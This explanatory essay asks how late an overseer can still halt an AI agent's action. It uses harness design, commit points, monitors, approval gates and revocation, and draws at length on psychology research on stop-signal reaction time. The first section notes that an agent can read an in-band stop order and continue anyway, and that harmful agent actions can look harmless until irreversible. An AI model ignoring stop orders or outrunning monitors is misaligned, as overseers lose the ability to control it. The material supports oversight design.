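# How late an overseer can still halt an AI agent's action

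## What decides whether a stop comes in time?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and allows to act through tools, such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. The model itself only writes text. The program around it, which Joshi (2026) calls the harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any action requested in it, and calls the model again with the result added to its input. The model's request for an action is a *tool call*. To send an email, for instance, the model writes the name of the mail tool, the recipient, the subject and the body, and the harness sends the email. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation for one agent framework, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the model produces a final response. A step is one request to the model and the tool runs that follow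 it.

The model never acts on the world directly. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, stresses that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that executes it, and that a halt can act on this program whatever the model writes. Some tool calls only read information. Others have a *side effect*, which is a change in the world such as sending a message, deleting a file or moving money. The *overseer* is the person or automated monitor able to order a stop.

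Every side effect has a *commit point*, after which the overseer can no longer prevent it. In *Stop Means Stop*, a study of the stop controls in agent software, Khan (2026) places this point where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. An email reaches it when the tool hands the message over for delivery, even if the recipient doesn't open it until the next morning. A payment reaches it with the request that captures the money.

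On the other side of the race stands the *stop latency*: the time from the first sign that an action should not go ahead to the moment a stop takes effect. A stop works only if

time of the first sign + stop latency < commit point.

### The links in a stop

Stop latency is the total time it takes for a sign of trouble to become visible to an overseer, for the overseer to notice it and decide that it warrants a stop, and for the software to receive the order and act on it.

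An invented example shows how little time there may be to spare. An agent is answering customers' letters while a monitor reads its working notes. At time zero, the agent writes in those notes that it will attach the company's payroll file to a reply. One step later, the software hands the email to the mail server. All but two of the durations below are made up. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which tested a monitor that reviews an agent's tool calls, measured 3.75 seconds for the agent's average step and 1.57 seconds for the monitor's review.

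| Event | Duration | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The notes reach the monitor | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| The monitor notices the problem and decides | 1.57 s | 1.87 s |
| The stop order reaches the software | 0.20 s | 2.07 s |
| The software halts the agent | 0.40 s | 2.47 s |
| Commit point: the email leaves | | 3.75 s |

The stop order arrives 1.28 seconds before the email is sent. It would arrive too late if the notes reached the monitor in batches and this one waited two seconds for its batch, if the monitor had a queue of other agents to review first, or if it asked a person to confirm the verdict. Even with a fast monitor, the order would be late if the network dropped it and sent it again two seconds later. The stop would also fail if the software checked for stop orders only between steps, because the email would be gone by the next check.

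Once the overseer has given the order, only the last two delays remain, 0.60 seconds in all. Subtracting them from the commit point gives the *last stopping moment*, which here is 3.15 seconds. An order given at 3.3 seconds fails even though the email has not been sent yet. This is awkward for anyone designing a stop button, because for a short while before every commit point the button is on the screen but pressing it can no longer stop that action.

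Engineers who design chemical plants estimate how long an operator will have to respond before they build. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, use process safety time, the interval between a failure and the hazardous event if no protective system acts. A first estimate divides the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate at which the process is moving. On one compressor the alarm sounded at 80 °C and the design limit was 120 °C, so the operator had as long as the gas took to warm by 40 degrees. Within that time the operator must detect the problem, understand it, decide and act. The industry guideline they cite recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that serves as a safety layer. The scenarios they simulated left far less time, and they concluded that an alarm with a human response could not count as effective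 protection there.

The same calculation is discouraging for human overseers who monitor agents as they run. Khan estimates that human decisions take seconds to minutes, while the agent in the example finishes a step in under four seconds.

Much depends on when the first sign of trouble appears, because a faster stop doesn't help if that sign comes after the commit point. Perez cites a monitor, built by Dhodapkar and Pishori, that caught 94.7 percent of an agent's violations with an average warning of 3.7 steps. At 3.75 seconds a step, that would be about 14 seconds, which is ample for an automated check but tight for a person. This is only a rough estimate, since the step count and the time per step come from different systems. In contrast, *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark that scores monitors on when they detect trouble, opens with an incident in which the agent's actions looked harmless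 until the damage was irreversible.

A fast stopping process also doesn't help if nobody starts it. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee halted the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view and the button worked immediately. When the stopping process never starts, the case is a *trigger failure*, which needs a different remedy from a slow stop. The transit authority afterwards ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

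The final link, from order to effect, depends heavily on the form the order takes. An *in-band stop* is text that the agent reads and may or may not obey. An *out-of-band stop* works outside the model by killing the process, revoking the credentials or cutting the network connection. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, designed an in-band halt notice that a server can append to the output of the agent's next command. By the time the agent reads the notice, that command has already run, so the notice can prevent only later actions, and only if the model obeys it. An out-of-band stop doesn't need the model's cooperation, but it also takes time to reach the right process or account.

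### One action, the rest of the run, and what is already done

"Stopping the agent" can mean three different things, and an overseer may succeed at one while failing at another.

The timing condition above covers a single action with a single commit point. An agent's run contains many such actions, and the condition applies to each one separately. An overseer who is too late to stop the first wrong email may still be in time to stop the next forty. *StepShield* gives the example of a detector that flags trouble at step 4 of 20 and so prevents 80 percent of the harmful actions downstream.

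Ending the run takes more than closing the program that started it, however. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists what can survive and still change the world after the visible process has exited: queued tasks, credentials derived from the original ones, triggers set to fire later, and effects prepared but not yet committed. The paper therefore allows a third answer to whether a run has stopped, "indeterminate", for when evidence is missing. Under its rules, the passage of time alone does not count as proof. Perez similarly points out that even if the model produces nothing further, the program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued.

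Stopping an agent leaves its completed actions in place, and undoing them is a separate operation. *Cordon* (2026), a design for treating an agent's actions as transactions, distinguishes local changes, which the software can roll back to an earlier state, from external effects, which may be irreversible once released. Whether a change can be undone depends on who controls the thing changed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies a file change that the software still holds in memory as reversible. It classifies deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control, sending an email, and posting to a public channel as irreversible. Some effects can be compensated for without being erased, as when a payment is refunded. Research has given little attention to undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long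 periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded offered any rollback mechanism.

Agent software may offer some ways to stop or undo an action but not others. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing groups of agents, compares frameworks separately on whether they can cancel work, block an effect beforehand, deal with effects under way, and roll back. A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel a task but warns that "success is not guaranteed", and it has no rollback.

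### Holding an action back or watching it go

So far, the agent has kept acting while the overseer decided. An *approval gate* instead holds an action before execution until someone approves or rejects it, so the action cannot reach its commit point before the decision is made. According to Khan, nothing the gate covers may execute during the pause, however long it lasts, and a rejected action must never execute. If the gate meets that standard, a slow overseer only delays the agent.

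A monitor that reviews actions while the agent continues does not delay the agent, but it has to stop each harmful action before it takes effect. A gate instead holds each action until a human or a machine has given a verdict. *StepSafe* (2026), for instance, describes an automated monitor that decides on each proposed action before it executes, which makes it a gate in the sense used here. If the software had held the payroll email until the review was over, stopping it would not have depended on a margin of 1.28 seconds. Holding actions this way adds a second or two to every step, and much more with a human reviewer.

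Gates can fail too, either because the overseer approves the wrong thing or because an action takes a route the gate does not cover. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends layering controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches every failure. It recommends the strongest controls where the stakes are high and the action is hard to reverse. Its examples of irreversible actions are ordinary office tasks: making payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages.

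### What human movement has to do with it

People face the same race when they try to stop their own movements. Someone who has started to press a key and then sees a reason not to will hold back only if the stopping process finishes before the process producing the movement. According to *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions*, the quantitative study of stopping goes back to the early 1980s, when Gordon Logan and colleagues proposed that an unobservable process cancels the movement. In their stop-signal task, people respond quickly to one signal but withhold the response when a second signal follows. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* describes the outcome as a race between a "go runner" and a "stop runner". The later the stop signal comes, the more likely the go runner is to win, as *Stopping eyes and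 hands* explains.

Psychologists have worked on this problem for four decades, while engineers of AI agents have only begun to face it. A successful stop leaves no movement to time, so psychologists had to estimate how long stopping takes from failed stops. They also had to distinguish people who stop slowly from people who, on some trials, never begin to stop.

The comparison has limits. The processes that start and stop a person's action belong to one nervous system, whereas an overseer and an agent are separate systems with a network between them. Software can hold a finished email for a week, but a person cannot pause halfway through throwing a ball. An agent can also have several actions under way at once, and it can read an order to stop and continue anyway. Laboratory timings in milliseconds therefore do not predict how fast an agent's overseer will be. The structure of the race may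 still apply, as may the practice of measuring the stop separately from the action it is meant to halt.

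## How do experiments measure how late a person can stop a movement?

Researchers use the stop-signal task to estimate the *stop-signal reaction time* (SSRT), the time a person needs to cancel a movement after a signal to stop. It is typically 200 to 250 milliseconds in healthy adults (Jana, Hannah and colleagues, 2020, *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*). Researchers have to calculate the SSRT from the trials on which people responded, and some assumptions behind that calculation hold only approximately.

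### The task

The first of the five studies by Jana and colleagues had ten participants and followed the usual procedure. A white square appeared on the screen for about half a second, followed by an arrow, which was the go signal. Participants pressed one key with the index finger if the arrow pointed left and another with the little finger if it pointed right. On a quarter of the trials, the arrow turned red after a short delay. This was the stop signal, and participants then tried not to press. Each person completed 450 go trials and 150 stop trials.

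The interval between the arrow and its change of colour is the *stop-signal delay*. The program adjusted it for each person, adding 50 milliseconds after every successful stop and subtracting 50 after every failure. This procedure, called tracking, settles near the delay at which a person stops half the time. In the first study, people stopped on 51 percent of stop trials, at an average delay of 237 milliseconds. Because tracking pushes everyone towards 50 percent, the success rate reveals little about how well a person stops. People differ in the delay at which they stop half the time and in the speed of their ordinary responses.

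In 2019 more than forty researchers published *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, with twelve recommendations, because laboratories were running the task in ways that made their results hard to compare and sometimes wrong. They recommend stop signals on 25 percent of trials and a wide range of delays, so that people gain little by waiting to see whether a signal will come. The stop signal should be easy to notice, because SSRT includes the time it takes to detect it. The go task should involve a simple choice, such as left or right. If the task is easier, people respond so quickly that the stop signal has to come almost immediately after the go signal, and the two interfere with each other.

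### The race model

Researchers studied stopping long before they could time it. *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) traces the idea of a race to a 1948 experiment in which Margaret Vince found that people could not hold back a response once the stop signal came more than 50 milliseconds after the go signal. In 1984, Logan and William Cowan gave the race a general mathematical form that does not assume any particular distribution of response times.

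In their model the person responds if the go process finishes before the stop process. If the stop signal comes at delay D, then

P(respond at delay D) = P(go time < D + SSRT).

Suppose first that a person's SSRT is always the same. The probability of responding is then the share of that person's ordinary go times that are shorter than D + SSRT. In an invented example, someone has an SSRT of 200 milliseconds and ten typical go times of 380, 400, 415, 430, 440, 450, 465, 490, 540 and 690 milliseconds.

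| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes at | Responses that escape | Average time of those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 360 ms | 0 of 10 | none |
| 210 ms | 410 ms | 2 of 10 | 390 ms |
| 260 ms | 460 ms | 6 of 10 | 419 ms |
| 310 ms | 510 ms | 8 of 10 | 434 ms |
| 360 ms | 560 ms | 9 of 10 | 446 ms |
| 510 ms | 710 ms | 10 of 10 | 470 ms |

Plotting the third column against the delay gives the inhibition function, which rises from zero to one as the signal comes later. The last column shows the prediction that responses made despite a stop signal should be faster on average than ordinary responses, because the stop process cancels the slow ones. In Jana and colleagues' first study, responses on failed stops averaged 416 milliseconds and ordinary go responses averaged 470.

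The inhibition function also depends on the go process. A person who responds more slowly will stop more often at any given delay, even if their stopping process is no faster. A person whose go times vary more will have a flatter inhibition function. Comparing two people's success at a single delay can therefore be misleading.

In the full version of the model, SSRT varies from trial to trial, as go times do. The probability of responding is then

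P(respond at delay D) = ∫ f(t) × [1 − F(t − D)] dt,

where f(t) is the density of go times and F(t − D) is the probability that a stop process started at delay D has finished by time t. The integral adds up, over all possible go times, the probability that the go process finishes at that moment while the stop process is still running.

On each trial there is a latest delay at which a stop signal would still have worked, namely the go time minus the SSRT. This is the same subtraction that gives the last stopping moment for an agent's action. Averaged over trials, it gives

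average latest delay = average go time − average SSRT.

### Estimating the stop-signal reaction time

That last equation can be turned round to give the simplest estimate of SSRT, which researchers call the mean method: take the average go time and subtract the average delay that tracking arrived at. For the first study of Jana and colleagues this gives

470 − 237 = 233 milliseconds.

The paper reports 216 milliseconds instead because Jana and colleagues used a different method, the *integration method*, which estimates when the stop process finished from the share of stop trials on which the person failed to stop. Researchers sort the person's go times from fastest to slowest, then count up the list until the share of go times counted equals the share of failed stops. In the consensus guide's example, a person completes 200 go trials and fails to stop on 45 percent of stop trials, so the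 stop process finished at about the 90th fastest go time. Subtracting the average delay from that time gives the SSRT.

In the first study about 49 percent of stops failed, so the cut falls just below the middle of each person's list of go times. Adding the reported SSRT of 216 milliseconds to the average delay of 237 puts the cut at 453 milliseconds on average, which is 17 milliseconds below the mean go time. Those 17 milliseconds account for the whole difference between 233 and 216.

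Only a little of this gap arises because people failed on 49 percent of stops rather than half. Jana and colleagues report a standard deviation of 94 milliseconds for go times in their first two studies combined, and with that spread, one percentage point near the middle of the list corresponds to roughly 2 milliseconds. The rest of the gap comes mostly from skew. A person can be several hundred milliseconds slower than usual but not several hundred faster, so reaction times have a long slow tail that pulls the mean above the median. Tracking, however, finds the delay at which people fail to stop half the time, and at that delay the stop process finishes at the *median* go time. Subtracting the delay from the mean therefore overstates SSRT by about the difference between the mean and the median.

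In the invented example, the true SSRT was 200 milliseconds. The ten go times have a mean of 470 and a median of 445, so tracking would settle at a delay of about 245. The mean method then gives 225 milliseconds, 25 too high. The integration method uses the fifth fastest go time, 440, and gives 195. If the slowest response took 790 milliseconds instead of 690, with no change in stopping, the mean method would give 235. The integration method would still give 195.

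The mean method can produce differences between groups that do not exist. If patients have more very slow responses than healthy volunteers, for example, it will make the patients look slower at stopping. The consensus guide therefore recommends a version of the integration method that assigns the longest possible response time to any go trial on which the person failed to respond. Matzke and colleagues point out that the mean method nevertheless became dominant because it is so easy to use.

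The integration method makes its own simplifying assumption, that SSRT is constant. When the signal comes late, only an unusually fast stop can succeed, and the SSRT estimate for that delay is too low. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a model of the whole distribution of stopping times, but this requires more assumptions about the distribution's shape.

Another solution is to study continuing movements, because the moment they stop is visible. *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions* used finger tapping. People took 199 milliseconds on average to stop tapping and 208 to start, which was not a statistically reliable difference. In the standard task, stopping usually looks much faster than starting, but only starting requires a choice between left and right. The tapping result agrees well with estimates from key presses, although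 the brain may not stop a continuing movement the same way it stops a single one.

For participants in Jana's first study, a stop signal had to come roughly 216 milliseconds before the key press it was meant to prevent. That interval covers everything from noticing the red arrow to keeping the finger from going down. Muscle recordings can divide it further, and they suggest that the brain's part takes less than the full interval.

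### When the stopping process never starts

The race model assumes that a stop process starts on every stop trial. In experiments, it sometimes fails to start, even when the signal comes early enough to leave ample time. These trigger failures raise the estimate of stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) even if stopping, once started, is no slower.

If the stop process fails to start on a proportion p of stop trials, then

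observed P(respond) = (1 − p) × P(respond in the race) + p.

Suppose the person in the invented example fails to start the stopping process on one stop trial in ten. At a delay of 210 milliseconds, the race alone would let 20 percent of responses escape. With the failures included, 0.9 × 20 + 10, or 28 percent, escape. The integration method then uses about the third fastest go time, 415 milliseconds, instead of the second fastest, 400, so the estimated SSRT rises from 190 to 205 milliseconds. At a delay of 160 milliseconds, 10 percent of responses would also escape, although without the failures this person would stop every time.

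To detect cases where the stop process fails to start, the consensus guide suggests adding some trials on which the stop signal appears together with the go signal, and leaving these trials out of the SSRT calculation. Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, developed a statistical method that estimates both how often the stop process fails to start and the distribution of its speed.

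Estimates of how often trigger failures occur vary widely. The Bayesian method gave an average of 8 to 9 percent of stop trials when applied to two older data sets. Jana and colleagues found about 4 percent in their first two studies. In *Reliability of triggering the stop process*, every participant had some trigger failures, and the estimates ranged from 2.5 to 45 percent. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* used people's movements to identify trials on which they seemed to have had enough time to stop but did not. These made up about 1 percent of stop trials, and most people had none. The tasks and definitions differed, so no single rate can be carried over to other situations.

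The size of the distortion also varies. In the first two studies by Jana and colleagues, the average SSRT was 205 milliseconds using the statistical model and 207 using the integration method. But they also cite modelling work suggesting that standard calculations can overstate the brain's stopping time by about 100 milliseconds.

People with schizophrenia tend to have long SSRTs, which psychologists had interpreted as a weakness in inhibiting responses. *Failures of cognitive control or attention?* reanalysed two sets of patient data with the Bayesian method to find out how much of the deficit came from stops that never began. As Heathcote and Matzke summarise it in *Winner takes all!*, patients did worse because they more often failed to start the stop process, not because the process was slow. A treatment that sped up stopping would therefore do little for such patients.

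The two problems may still be related. *Reliability of triggering the stop process* reports that people with more trigger failures also tended to have longer SSRTs, with a correlation of 0.55. Inattention could cause both, by making people miss some signals and notice others late.

### When going and stopping interfere with each other

All these methods use go times from trials without a stop signal to represent the go process on trials with one. This is valid only if the stop signal doesn't affect the go process until the stop process has finished, an assumption psychologists call *context independence*. The model also assumes *stochastic independence*, meaning that within a trial you can't predict the speed of one process from the speed of the other.

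The usual check is whether failed stops are faster than ordinary "go" responses, as the race model requires. A group average can pass this test even when some individuals fail it. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* examined 8,464 participants in a large American study of adolescent development. Failed stops averaged 456 milliseconds and go responses 543, but the order was reversed for 524 participants, or 6.2 percent.

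Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, looked for such reversals at each stop-signal delay separately. They collected 14 data sets with 675 people and 25 experimental conditions, and compared each failed stop with the go trial just before it, so that gradual changes in a person's speed would not affect the result. According to the race model, failed stops should be fastest when the delay is shortest, as in the table above. But at delays under 200 milliseconds they were on average slower than ordinary responses, so something about the early stop signal had slowed the go process without stopping it.

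The evidence is strong for the data taken together and weaker for any one experiment. Only 6 of the 25 conditions showed a statistically significant violation when Bissett and colleagues analysed them separately, partly because people seldom fail to stop at short delays, which leaves few such trials to analyse. But delays of 200 milliseconds or less are common, making up 53 percent of stop trials in the conditions that used tracking. When Bissett and colleagues left out trials with delays below 200 milliseconds, the estimated SSRT became significantly shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. The average delay in Jana's fifth study was 170 milliseconds, which is within this short range.

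Trigger failures cannot explain the result. If the stop process never starts, the go process runs alone, so the response should take no longer than an ordinary one. Bissett and colleagues suggest that triggering may be a matter of degree, so that a weak stop process slows the response without preventing it.

They consider two kinds of explanation. Short delays may be special, for instance because people perceive two signals so close together as one event, or because their attention has to cover both. Researchers could then drop the affected trials, but this would often discard much of the data, especially for people who respond quickly and stop slowly. Alternatively, the strength of the stop process may vary at every delay, with its effect on the go process visible only when the signal comes early and has more time to act. Dropping trials would then hide the problem, and researchers would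 need a new model.

Other experiments have not found the violations. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* ran four checks, including the one Bissett and colleagues had used, and none showed a violation. Its go task was very easy, with arrow keys that matched the arrows on the screen, which may explain why its results differed. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* supports this explanation. When people had to compare two numbers that were close together, failed stops were only 21 milliseconds faster than go responses, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the numbers were far apart, the difference was 62 milliseconds. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* also points to task complexity, and says that how often violations occur is still under discussion.

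### Models in which the two processes interact

Behaviour in the task looks like the outcome of a race between independent go and stop processes, even though the neurons that start an eye movement and those that hold the gaze inhibit one another. Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, proposed an interactive race model to resolve this paradox. In the model, activity in a "go" unit grows towards a threshold, and a "stop" unit can suppress that growth. They fitted the model to the behaviour of two monkeys and compared it with recordings from neurons. In the best version, the go process continues undisturbed during a long first stage, while the brain registers the stop signal, and is then interrupted very briefly and powerfully. Because the two processes interact only at the very end, SSRT calculated from the independent race model remains a good measure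 of how long stopping takes.

A later version, the blocked-input model, cuts off the input to the go unit instead of suppressing the unit itself. It fits the monkeys' behaviour at least as well, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone how the brain stops a movement.

*The Pause-then-Cancel model of human action-stopping* (Diesburg and Wessel, 2021) departs further from the original race model. Building on recordings from rats, it divides stopping into a fast pause and a slower cancellation. Any striking signal can trigger the pause, which delays the movement and gives the cancellation time to stop it. In rats, some neurons responded to the stop signal within 15 milliseconds whether or not the animal went on to stop, while neurons associated with cancellation took 60 to 80 milliseconds. A pause without a successful cancellation would produce a late response, which is the pattern Bissett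 and colleagues found at short delays.

The simple race model is still a reasonable way to estimate average stopping time under the conditions in which it works. The handbook chapter by Matzke and colleagues cites simulations in which small violations of independence had little effect on SSRT as long as people failed on about half the stop trials. The consensus guide advises against estimating SSRT for anyone whose failed stops are slower than their go responses, or who responds on fewer than 25 or more than 75 percent of stop trials. It recommends at least 50 stop trials per person when comparing groups, and warns that this may not be enough for reliable conclusions about an individual. Small differences call for caution even when these conditions are met, since the choice between two standard methods changed the result by 17 milliseconds in the example from Jana and colleagues.

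### Slowing down in order to stop

People who expect a stop signal respond more slowly, even on trials where no signal comes. Researchers usually measure this by having people do the same left-or-right task with and without stop signals and comparing their go times. *The role of the SLC6A3 3’ UTR VNTR in nicotine effects* found slower responses in the version with stop signals, even though the instructions told people not to wait for the signals.

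The slowing grows with the chance of a signal. In *Proactive and reactive inhibitory control in eating disorders*, 0, 15, 25 or 35 percent of the trials in a block had a stop signal. As the percentage rose, people made go responses more slowly and stopped successfully more often. Expectations on a single trial also affect stopping. In *Using subjective expectations to model the neural underpinnings of proactive inhibition*, people stopped on 59 percent of trials when they had expected a signal and on 46 percent when they had not.

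The race model explains why slowing helps. Suppose the person in the invented example responds 50 milliseconds later on every trial. With a stop signal at 260 milliseconds, the person now stops eight responses in ten instead of four, although the SSRT is still 200 milliseconds. But the person is also slower on the three quarters of trials that have no stop signal.

Expecting a signal may also speed up the stop process itself. *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition* compared stop signals on one third of trials with stop signals on one sixth. When signals were more frequent, people slowed by 91 milliseconds more and SSRT was 38 milliseconds shorter. Bissett and colleagues doubt that such reductions in SSRT are real. When they compared 40 with 20 percent stop signals, they found the reduction only among people who had mostly short delays, for whom the race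 model is least reliable. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* tested the effect in a larger sample and found faster stopping when signals were frequent, with no sign that the race model was violated. So the effect is probably real, at least in easy tasks.

It is less clear that slowing explains why each person stops better. In *Electrophysiological Evidence for Distinct Proactive Control Mechanisms in a Stop-Signal Task*, people slowed down and stopped more often when stop signals were more likely, but those who slowed most were not the ones whose stopping improved most. How closely people attend to the signal may well vary independently of how cautiously they respond.

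This slowing causes problems for experimenters. Some participants respond more and more slowly, as if trying to beat the tracking procedure, and a few slow down so much that the delay cannot keep up and they stop far more than half the time. More moderate slowing makes the integration method underestimate SSRT unless researchers apply it to each block of trials separately. Jana and colleagues showed participants their average response time after every block and encouraged them to keep it steady, between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds.

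## At what point can a movement no longer be called back?

The stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) measures how early a stop signal must come, not how far a movement can develop before it becomes unstoppable. Researchers have looked for this commit point by recording brain activity, muscle activity and finger pressure while people try to stop. In many successful stops, the muscle has already begun to act. The unstoppable part of the movement is short, and its length depends partly on the key or button.

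### The idea of a final, unstoppable stage

Psychologists have often divided an action into a controlled stage, in which the person can still change or cancel it, and a *ballistic stage*, which runs to its end whatever the person decides. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett wrote in 1958 of a "point of no return". The idea fitted the theory that the brain assembles a motor program before a movement starts. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* explains that such a program contains all the information needed for the movement, which can then unfold without further control. However, a person might still be able to cancel the program while it is running.

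Rapid eye movements come closest to being ballistic, meaning impossible to stop once triggered. According to *Stopping eyes and hands*, once the eye muscles have received the order to move, a sudden command to the opposing muscles cannot stop the movement.

The question is hard to study with key presses, because the computer registers only whether the key went down. For *In search of the point of no return* (1990), Ritske De Jong and colleagues measured how hard people squeezed and recorded electrical activity from the brain and the muscles. They found that people could cut a response short at any time during its preparation. *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping* (Raud, Thunberg and colleagues, 2022) groups this work with other early studies in which people stopped muscle activity at any time before the movement was complete. The stop seemed to act on the motor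 cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles, and also at a later point on the path to the muscles.

Later researchers have read the 1990 results in opposite ways. *To Go or Not to Go* (2021), a study of grip force, treats them as evidence against a ballistic stage and suggests that the all-or-none view arose because most experiments used key presses. Jana and colleagues cite them as evidence for one. The two readings are compatible if the ballistic stage begins late. People who can still stop after the muscle has started cannot have passed a point of no return in the brain before then, but they may reach one shortly afterwards.

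### From the stop signal to the muscle

Jana and colleagues timed the steps of stopping a movement in five studies, with 83 people in the final analyses. Everyone did a version of the arrow task while electrodes on the skin over their finger muscles recorded muscle activity (electromyography).

In the first two studies, with 42 people, the electrodes picked up a burst of muscle activity on about half of the successful stops, even though the key never went down. These *partial muscle responses* grew to about half the size of the burst that accompanies a key press, then began to decline an average of 147 milliseconds after the stop signal.

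Such bursts were probably normal responses cut off by the stop signal, rather than weak ones that would never have moved the key. For roughly the first 55 milliseconds, they looked the same as the start of a real key press. They were also larger when the stop signal came later, as expected if a normal response had longer to build up, whereas a weak response would have no reason to grow with the delay.

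In the third study, Jana and colleagues tested whether stopping a movement affects the rest of the body. While 17 people did the task with the left hand, the researchers applied magnetic pulses over the motor cortex to make a muscle in the resting right forearm twitch. The size of the twitch shows how readily the brain can drive the muscle at that moment. At 140 milliseconds after the stop signal, the twitches were clearly smaller on successful stops than on ordinary trials. The brain therefore appears to suppress movement broadly, not just in the finger being stopped. Commands took about 23 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, close to the 20 milliseconds between this suppression and the decline in finger muscle activity.

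In the last two studies, with 24 people, scalp recordings picked up brief bursts of the beta rhythm (13 to 30 cycles per second) over the right front of the brain. These bursts came at an average of 115 milliseconds in one study and 129 in the other. People with earlier bursts tended to have an earlier decline in muscle activity.

| Event | Approximate time after the stop signal | Averages in the separate studies |
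|---|---|---|
| Burst of activity over the right frontal brain | 120 ms | 115 and 129 ms |
| Broad suppression of the motor system | 140 ms | 140 ms |
| Muscle activity starts to decline | 160 ms | 146 to 169 ms |
| SSRT estimated from key presses | 220 ms | 204 to 219 ms |

The order of events is better established than the exact times, which come from different groups of people. The magnetic pulses came at intervals of 20 milliseconds, so the suppression could have begun before 140 milliseconds. The difference from ordinary trials was not statistically significant at 160 milliseconds, but it was significant again at 180 milliseconds.

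The evidence for the frontal step is the weakest. Beta bursts appeared on only about 15 percent of successful stops, compared with 10 or 11 percent before the stop signal. In the fifth study, muscle activity declined equally early on stops with and without a burst. Jana and colleagues suspect that scalp recordings are too noisy to catch most bursts, but they leave open whether the bursts cause the stop.

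### Why the muscle stops before the SSRT

In the first two studies, muscle activity began to decline 60 milliseconds before the SSRT, which averaged 207 milliseconds. Jana and colleagues favour a mechanical explanation. Researchers calculate SSRT from the times of key presses, which lag behind muscle activity because the muscle has to build up force, overcome the finger's inertia and push the key down. Once the muscle has done enough of this, the key will go down even if the brain's command stops.

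On average in these studies, the stop signal came about 270 milliseconds after the arrow, and an uninterrupted key press would have come at about 488. Raud and colleagues reanalysed the published recordings and found that the muscle became active about 118 milliseconds before the key registered, which puts its start at about 370. Its activity began to fall at about 417, so the stop took effect almost 50 milliseconds after the muscle had started.

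The stop signal, however, had to come by about 281 milliseconds (the time of the key press minus the SSRT), some 90 milliseconds before the finger muscle became active. A signal that appears just as the muscle becomes active is therefore normally too late, although a stop already under way can still cancel the press at that point.

Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025), in *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, reanalysed the recordings from the third study to measure when muscle activity stopped as well as when it began to decline. On average, the decline began at 155 milliseconds and ended at 201, only 17 milliseconds before the SSRT. Muscle activity was therefore still declining for most of the gap between the start of the decline and the SSRT. On about a third of successful stops, the muscle was still active after the SSRT.

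Estimates of the ballistic stage vary with the movement. Jana and colleagues cite about 15 milliseconds for eye movements in monkeys and about 50 for human reaching. Their own simulations gave 35 milliseconds or more for key presses.

The cause may not always be mechanical. *Computational Mechanisms Mediating Inhibitory Control of Coordinated Eye-Hand Movements* (Jana, Gopal and Murthy, 2021) reviews experiments in which people looked and reached towards a target, but had to redirect both movements if a second target appeared. The results fitted a model in which the hand movement could not be stopped during the last 45 milliseconds of its preparation. In their account, the stop process fades once the eye has moved, and the hand then follows the eye to the wrong place. Since arm muscles become active about 100 milliseconds before the hand moves, this point of no return may come after the muscles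 have become active.

### The same measurement with a lighter button

Raud and colleagues recorded thumb muscle activity in 46 people and found the decline at 165 milliseconds, close to the earlier result. But they detected partial responses on only 23 percent of successful stops. Their button offered very little resistance, which may explain much of the difference.

| | Raud and colleagues | Recordings from Jana and colleagues |
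|---|---|---|
| Muscle onset to registered press | 57 ms | 118 ms |
| Successful stops with a partial muscle response | 23% | about half |
| Start of muscle decline to SSRT | 33 ms | 60 ms |

With a light button, a small burst of muscle activity is enough to register a press, so fewer bursts end as successful stops. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the button, because the studies also used different muscles and the people in Oslo responded more slowly. Slow responders had fewer partial responses in general. Still, *Has stopping stopped making sense* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026), a review of stopping tasks, also concludes that the mechanical delay varies with the stiffness of the button, the part of the body used, and whether people press or release.

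These percentages also depend on how researchers detect the bursts, so none of them is a fixed property of human stopping. Jana and colleagues compared muscle activity with its level at rest, whereas Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues compared it with the peak on ordinary responses. With that second criterion, Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues found bursts on 70 percent of successful stops in the third study.

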